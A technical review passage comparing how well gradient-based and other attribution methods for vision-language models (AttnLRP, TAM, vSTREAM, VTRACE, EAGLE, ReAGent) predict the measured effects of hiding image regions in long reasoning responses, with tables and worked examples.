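Only an actual removal can tell them apart, and a few removals may be enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. The method measures the effects of some components exactly and uses the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Consistency across prompts is unlikely to help with image regions, which differ between pictures. But the errors on a single prompt also tend to go in one direction, so a few removals could reveal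 a shared bias.

Kramár and colleagues rank components by gradient, test the highest-ranked ones by actual patching, and then patch random subsets of the rest to estimate how large any missed effect could be. With 50 image regions, one could compute the gradient, remove the top ten regions individually, and remove five random subsets of the other 40. That takes the equivalent of about 18 forward passes instead of 51. A large drop from removing one of the subsets would show an effect that the gradient did not predict, such as that of a region on a flat part of the response or a pair of redundant regions.

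## How gradient scores fare against removal tests

The most direct comparison between gradient scores and removals comes from Kang and colleagues, who introduced vSTREAM in April 2026. They tested four reasoning models (Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, MiMo-VL-7B-RL and Cosmos-Reason1-7B) on maths, science, documents, code and general photographs, with 1,000 test examples for each category. The models wrote their responses by greedy decoding, which should favour first-order scores. Kang and colleagues hid image regions by blocking attention and compared each method's scores with the measured effects.

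Each cell below gives the LDS followed by the top-5 drop. The radiology questions come from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images.

| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Average of four models | Radiology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.29 / 0.14 |
| Attention | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.41 / 0.32 | 0.41 / 0.32 |
| Pixel gradient (InputGrad) | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.58 / 0.71 |
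| LibraGrad | – | 0.66 / 0.85 | – |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| TAM | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 0.88 |
| vSTREAM | 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.67 / 0.84 |
| Removing each region | – | 0.72 / 1.02 | – |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.30 and measured removal reaches only 0.72, so the useful range is narrow. The pixel gradient covers about four fifths of that range, and AttnLRP about 95%. On top-5 drop, the pixel gradient covers about three quarters of the distance from random scores to measured removal, and AttnLRP about 85%.

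LDS and top-5 drop can rank the same methods differently. On science questions with Qwen3-VL, the pixel gradient has a higher LDS than AttnLRP (0.71 against 0.66), but hiding AttnLRP's top five regions affects the response much more (a top-5 drop of 1.08 against 0.68). Science images have a median of 45 regions, so LDS mostly reflects the order of the roughly 40 regions outside the top five. Top-5 drop is the better guide for finding the few regions a response depends on.

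Small gaps in the table mean little, because the default vSTREAM set-up on Qwen3-VL scores differently across the paper's own tables. Its average LDS is 0.72 in three tables and 0.70 in a fourth, and its LDS on documents alone is 0.74 in one table and 0.70 in another. The differences between AttnLRP, TAM and vSTREAM fall within that spread, but the pixel gradient trails by more. The choice of regions matters about as much as the choice of method. Clustering with features from CLIP, another vision model, instead of DINOv3 lowered vSTREAM's LDS from 0.72 to 0.63.

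### How vSTREAM learns from removals

For a span $S$ and a region $R_k$, vSTREAM takes each attention head and averages its weights from the span's tokens to the region's vision tokens. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads gives 784 averages per region, which form a vector $f_k$. The region's score is

$$s_k = w \cdot f_k,$$

where $w$ has one learned weight per head and stays the same for every image.

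To learn $w$, Kang and colleagues hid 32 random sets of regions in each training image and measured the drop in log-probability for each set. They predicted each drop by summing the scores of the hidden regions, and chose the $w$ that gave the highest Pearson correlation between predicted and measured drops. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the log-probability would fall by 0.4. The reported $R^2$ of 0.65 between predicted and actual effects is the square of the reported correlation of 0.81, so it doesn't test the size of the scores either.

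Anyone reimplementing the method should check the signs. One equation in the paper marks removed regions with −1 and retained regions with +1. For a removed set $M$, the prediction is then

$$\sum_k s_k - 2\sum_{k \in M} s_k,$$

which falls when $M$ contains important regions. Fitting it to the measured drop would give important regions negative scores. Marking removed regions with 1 and the others with 0 avoids this.

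vSTREAM has an advantage in the comparison because it trains on the same kind of removal, on the same models, as the test uses. The gradient methods have no training at all. When Kang and colleagues trained the formula on one task and tested it on the other four, the average for Qwen3-VL was 0.59 for LDS and 0.58 for top-5 drop. The pixel gradient does better, at 0.64 and 0.76. Training on a mixture of all five tasks gave the results in the table.

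The radiology result is hard to reconcile with this. A formula trained only on natural images reached an LDS of 0.67 on medical images, but a formula trained on the general photographs reached 0.57 to 0.64 on the other four tasks. The two results may not be comparable, because Kang and colleagues don't say which model they used for the radiology test. On those questions, AttnLRP came within 0.01 of vSTREAM's LDS without training.

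Kang and colleagues trained the formula only on responses with correct answers. For incorrect responses, which people are most likely to want to check, the match between predicted and measured effects worsens after about 20% of the reasoning.

### What the pixel gradient and TAM measured

Kang and colleagues compute the length of the pixel gradient separately for each response token, and their formulas have no step that combines the tokens into a single target. If they added the maps afterwards, each region's score would be a sum of gradient lengths, whereas a single backward pass from the summed target gives the length of the summed gradient. The figures of 0.64 and 0.76 therefore don't measure how accurate the single-pass version is.

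The pixel gradient is also at a disadvantage in this test because its scores have no sign and because it measures sensitivity to pixels, while the test blocks attention to vision tokens.

Kang and colleagues also write the starting relevance in their version of AttnLRP as the token's log-probability, whereas LRP normally starts from the logit. Adding such maps over a response would give a token with a probability of 0.5 about 69 times the total relevance of a token with a probability of 0.99. In the reply "York, about 60.", the word "about" would count for more than any other token.

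The result for TAM (Token Activation Map), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, is harder to interpret because published descriptions of the method disagree. Kang and colleagues describe it as multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector it acts on. Liang and colleagues, who build on TAM, describe it as multiplying the hidden state at each vision token by the matrix that produces the logits, taking the logit of the target word, and then suppressing the influence of earlier words. The two calculations can produce quite different maps. If Kang and colleagues ran what their formula describes, the 0.69 and 0.99 are results for a simpler method that weights attention by the length of the value vectors.

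### Blurring the image in small groups of tokens

Yuan and colleagues compared their own method, VTRACE, with seven others in September 2026. They used six sets of visual reasoning questions, generated one greedy response of up to 2,048 tokens per question, and attributed the complete response, including the reasoning. They ran deletion and insertion tests that blur the image's pixels. In a joint version of the tests, they ranked vision tokens and question tokens together.

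The table averages their results for Qwen3-VL-8B over the six sets.

| Method | Basis | Image only: insertion | Image only: deletion | Joint: insertion | Joint: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | All routes between tokens | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |
| AttnLRP | Backward pass with changed rules | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | Routes traced back a few steps | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
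| IFR | Flow of information between token states | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through a network built from attention | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Attention Rollout | Attention matrices multiplied across layers | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| HETA | Gradients with second derivatives | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| ReAGent | Replacing input tokens | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |

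When only image regions are ranked, AttnLRP is the best existing method on deletion and ties with FlashTrace for best on insertion. Its place ranges from second to fifth on deletion and from second to sixth on insertion, depending on the question set. Its worst results are on MathVerse, a set of diagram-based maths problems.

AttnLRP does less well on the magnitude-aligned version of the scores. On image-only insertion it averages 0.414, behind VTRACE (0.496), Attention Rollout (0.445), FlashTrace (0.439) and IFR (0.427). Part of the reason may be that the test sorts scores by absolute size, and AttnLRP, unlike VTRACE, gives some patches negative scores.

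The ranking also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues repeated the image-only test on InternVL3.5-8B with three of the question sets. AttnLRP came sixth out of eight on both insertion and deletion, behind HETA, which had ranked near the bottom on Qwen3-VL-8B. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the reversal. In Kang and colleagues' tests, AttnLRP's average LDS stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 on all four models.

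AttnLRP's deletion score was worse on wrong answers than on correct ones, rising from 0.348 to 0.405 in MathVista and from 0.403 to 0.470 in MMMU. Its insertion score was slightly better on wrong answers, by 0.014 in MathVista and 0.020 in MMMU. The other methods show much the same pattern, so it probably reflects the responses more than the attribution.

### Indirect routes and the balance between image and text

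VTRACE starts from the content that each token adds to later tokens through attention. It subtracts the average content for that type of token (image or prompt), because a component shared by every image token can't distinguish one from another. It then measures how far the remainder points in the same direction as the receiving token's total update, discards negative values and averages over layers. This produces the matrix of direct contributions from which VTRACE adds up all routes. The score for token $r$ is

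$$u_r = \big(1 + \mathrm{In}(r)\big)\,\mathrm{Out}(r),$$

where $\mathrm{In}(r)$ is the credit that reaches the token from earlier tokens and $\mathrm{Out}(r)$ is the credit that flows from it to the response.

Most of the image's credit comes through indirect routes. The image receives 0.7% of the credit for the final answer with direct contributions alone, 1.6% with routes of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight, and 8.5% with all routes. Leaving out the indirect routes lowered VTRACE's image-only insertion score from 0.631 to 0.578 and raised its deletion score from 0.327 to 0.362, roughly matching AttnLRP's scores.

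However, AttnLRP's backward pass already follows every route through the hidden states of the reasoning tokens, so missing routes can't explain why it trails VTRACE. The difference must come from how the two methods weight the routes, from the sorting by absolute size, or from errors that a backward pass accumulates over many layers.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the existing methods rank image tokens too low relative to text tokens. In one example, a model correctly counts two dogs in a photograph. The top ten tokens from IFR and FlashTrace include option letters and punctuation but no image patches, while the top ten from VTRACE include seven image patches.

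To balance the two, VTRACE measures how much the response's log-probability falls when padding replaces the image, the prompt or both, and uses Shapley values to find the image's share $s$ of the total effect. It then multiplies every image score by

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\sum_{\text{prompt}} u}{\sum_{\text{image}} u}.$$

If the image's share is 0.4, but its scores add up to 10 and the prompt's scores add up to 90, then $\lambda = (0.4/0.6) \times 9 = 6$. Multiplying the image scores by 6 raises their total to 60, which is 40% of the new total of 150.

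This step takes three extra forward passes. It improved joint insertion from 0.602 to 0.610 and joint deletion from 0.200 to 0.187, so it explains only a small part of VTRACE's lead. Multiplying all image scores by the same number doesn't change their order, so readers who only want to compare image regions can skip this step.

### Why a perturbation method can lose to a backward pass

ReAGent repeatedly replaces input tokens with plausible alternatives from a separate language model and updates each token's score according to how the response's probability changes. The removal test also measures changes in the model's output, yet ReAGent comes last on average in both versions of the test.

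Sampling noise is one likely cause of disagreement between gradient scores and removal tests. Suppose each run hides a random half of 784 vision tokens, and the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. We estimate a token's effect by comparing the runs that hide it with the runs that show it. After $m$ runs, the estimate has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.2 after 100 runs. If hiding the whole image lowers the log-probability by 2, the average token accounts for about 0.003, far below the standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 40,000 runs.

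Redundancy adds to the problem, because replacing a few tokens in York's bar leaves neighbouring tokens that show nearly the same thing. ReAGent also takes its replacements from a text model, whereas the test blurs pixels. A word is a strange substitute for an image patch.

Kang and colleagues' removal baseline avoids these problems. It hides a whole region at a time, needs no sampling, and seems to use much the same intervention as the test. With 50 regions, it takes 51 forward passes. Measuring changes in the model's output therefore works well for a few dozen regions but poorly for hundreds of separate tokens when only a small number of forward passes is allowed. A backward pass has no sampling noise at either scale, but it has the errors of a linear estimate.

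Yuan and colleagues also compared the methods with direct removal on four questions. They blurred each patch in turn and calculated how much of the total measured effect lay in each method's top 20% of patches. VTRACE captured 0.50 and 0.42 on two questions, against 0.46 and 0.35 for the best of the other methods. It tied with FlowTracer on another and scored below AttnLRP on the last. Four questions are too few to rank the methods, but they suggest that the gap between VTRACE and the backward pass is modest when patches are blurred one at a time.

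### A search that optimises the test

Chen and colleagues take a different approach with EAGLE, which uses no gradients and searches directly for the regions that matter. It divides the image into superpixels and scores a set $S$ of them by

$$F(S) = \sum_i \Big[\, p(y_i \mid S) + 1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S) \,\Big],$$

where $V$ is the full set of superpixels and the sum runs over the chosen response tokens. The first probability is high if $S$ alone is enough to produce the token. The second is low if the model can't produce the token without $S$.

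Testing every possible set would take too long, so EAGLE adds one superpixel at a time, always choosing the one that raises $F$ most. The table shows this for the word "York" in the ticket chart, with three regions and invented probabilities.

| Set being tested | Probability with only this set visible | Probability with this set hidden | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Legend | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
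| Title | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Bars and legend | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Bars and title | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.15 |

EAGLE's search picks the bars first and then the legend. The title comes last because adding it doesn't increase $F$. Each region's score is the increase in $F$ when that region is added. The legend alone doesn't help the model, but EAGLE ranks it second because it tests the legend together with the bars. A gradient at the intact image can't test such combinations.

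Ordering $N$ regions takes $\tfrac{1}{2}N^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}N$ steps of this kind, and each involves two different pictures. Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE takes 177 to 804 seconds per example. They tested two gradient methods, which were faster. LLaVA-CAM, which combines a layer's activations with gradients of token probabilities, took 12 to 54 seconds, and Xing and colleagues' version of iGOS++, a gradient-guided mask search, took 31 to 63 seconds. EAGLE uses less memory, at 9 to 18 GB compared with 19 to 97 GB for the gradient methods.

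Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, and InternVL3.5-4B on image captions (MS COCO) and visual questions (MMVP). The table averages the scores for whole sentences over the four models.

| Method | Captions: insertion | Captions: deletion | Difference | Questions: insertion | Questions: deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.550 | 0.564 | −0.014 | 0.759 | 0.761 | −0.003 |
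| iGOS++ | 0.562 | 0.521 | 0.041 | 0.753 | 0.742 | 0.011 |
| EAGLE | 0.678 | 0.454 | 0.224 | 0.796 | 0.715 | 0.081 |

The difference between a method's insertion and deletion scores is easier to interpret than either score alone. Hiding the top ten regions leaves the same picture as restoring all the others to a blank image. If both tests hide regions in the same way, the deletion score of a ranking therefore equals the insertion score of the reverse ranking. A difference of zero means that the method's ranking scores no better than its reverse.

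LLaVA-CAM failed by this measure, with a negative difference in five of the eight combinations of model and task. Chen and colleagues note that it is sensitive to the choice of layer, which may explain the failure. Beating LLaVA-CAM is weak evidence about gradients in general, because AttnLRP and even the plain pixel gradient clearly beat random scores in Kang and colleagues' tests.

EAGLE also has a built-in advantage because its search optimises the two quantities that the test measures, maximising the probability with regions visible and minimising it with regions hidden. Its scores are therefore best read as an estimate of how well any ordering of the same superpixels could do.

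For visual questions, EAGLE's whole-sentence insertion score was about 5% higher than that of the better gradient method, which doesn't match the reported 20.6% gain. The gain is closer to 20% on the tokens that depend most on the image. Most tokens in a short answer barely change when the image does, which brings the whole-sentence scores of all three methods closer together.

### Overlap with objects

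Another kind of test checks whether the map covers the object a person would point to. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the area shared by the map and the outlined object, divided by the total area the two cover together, averaged over images. Kang and colleagues measured mIoU for Qwen3-VL on three sets of outlined objects.

| Set of images | Attention | Pixel gradient | AttnLRP | TAM | vSTREAM |
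|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| COCO | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| RefCOCO | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The segmentation scores barely separate the methods. Attention trails AttnLRP by 0.06 on ImageNet-Segmentation, but by 0.31 on LDS with the same model. Low segmentation scores also aren't evidence that a map is unfaithful. If a dog covers 100 vision tokens and the model recognises its breed from 25 of them, a perfectly faithful map would highlight only those 25 and score 0.25.

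Liang and colleagues use overlap as their main measure. They test LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL models on captions and related tasks, explaining one word at a time. Their method transforms the image in several ways, so that the patch boundaries fall in different places, and averages the resulting maps. With Qwen2-VL-2B, the full method scored 37.2 for overlap on GranDf, a set of detailed captions, compared with 30.8 for TAM.

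The method also subtracts a combined map for the earlier words. An earlier word gets more weight in that map if the model's most likely next tokens at its position overlap little with those for the current word. This weighting is meant to avoid subtracting evidence that the two words share.

The subtraction can still remove real evidence. Suppose the map for "60" in the ticket chart scores the bars 0.9, the axis 0.5 and the title 0.4, and the combined map for earlier words scores them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The best-fitting multiple of the combined map is 1.5, so the subtraction leaves 0.6, −0.1 and −0.2. The method sets negative values to zero, so only the bars remain, even though the model would have needed the axis to read "60". Hiding the axis would reveal the error, but an overlap test that expects the bars would give the corrected map a higher score.

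Chen and colleagues also include a pointing test, which counts a map as correct if its highest point falls inside the object. EAGLE beat TAM by 36% with boxes around the objects and by 43% with exact outlines. The test checks only one point per map, so a map can pass and still rank the other regions badly.

### Where the rankings agree and clash

The studies that hide parts of the image differ in several ways at once, which makes their rankings difficult to combine.

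| Study | What the test scores | What it hides | Backward-pass methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Log-probability of spans of reasoning | Regions, by blocking attention | Pixel gradient, LibraGrad, AttnLRP |
| Yuan and colleagues | Average log-probability of the whole response, as a probability | Groups of vision tokens, by blurring pixels | AttnLRP, HETA |
| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities of the tokens in a caption or answer | Superpixels | LLaVA-CAM, iGOS++ |

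On Qwen3-VL-8B, Kang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both find AttnLRP among the best methods that need no training, although their removal methods and units differ. This is the strongest evidence that a backward pass can find important image regions in long reasoning responses, but it applies to a backward pass with changed rules. The only plain gradient in these tests, Kang and colleagues' pixel gradient, did worse.

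Results for attention differ between studies. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Attention Rollout scored far below AttnLRP, with an LDS of 0.41 and a top-5 drop of 0.32. In Yuan and colleagues' image-only test, Attention Rollout and AttnLRP each did better on insertion in three of the six question sets, but AttnLRP did better on deletion in all six.

Differences in smoothness could explain this. Attention maps may be smoother than AttnLRP's, so restoring their top patches would bring back connected pieces of the image, which the vision encoder can use. Restoring scattered patches leaves sharp specks in a blurred picture. Deletion favors scattered maps, because blurring scattered patches damages more of the image. Kang and colleagues add up scores within fixed regions before testing them, which removes any advantage from smoothness. This explanation is untested, but averaging AttnLRP's scores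 over regions before the insertion test would be a simple check.

None of these rankings directly compares a summed gradient with the per-token gradients of the same response. Yuan and colleagues include no plain gradient, and Kang and colleagues define theirs token by token. For gradient times input and AttnLRP, the comparison is unnecessary because the per-token scores add up to the scores from a single pass. Yuan and colleagues describe AttnLRP as needing one backward pass per response token, but if they added up the signed maps, a single pass would have produced the same scores. It would have been faster but probably used about as much memory. They report 87 GB for AttnLRP on a sequence of about 3,000 tokens, compared with 31 GB for VTRACE.

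The comparison matters for gradient norms and for methods that discard negative values. A fair test would keep the responses, regions and removals fixed and compute the LDS for both the length of the summed gradient and the sum of the lengths of the per-token gradients. Adding the signed score from the same backward pass would show how much of the error comes from the missing sign and how much from cancellation.
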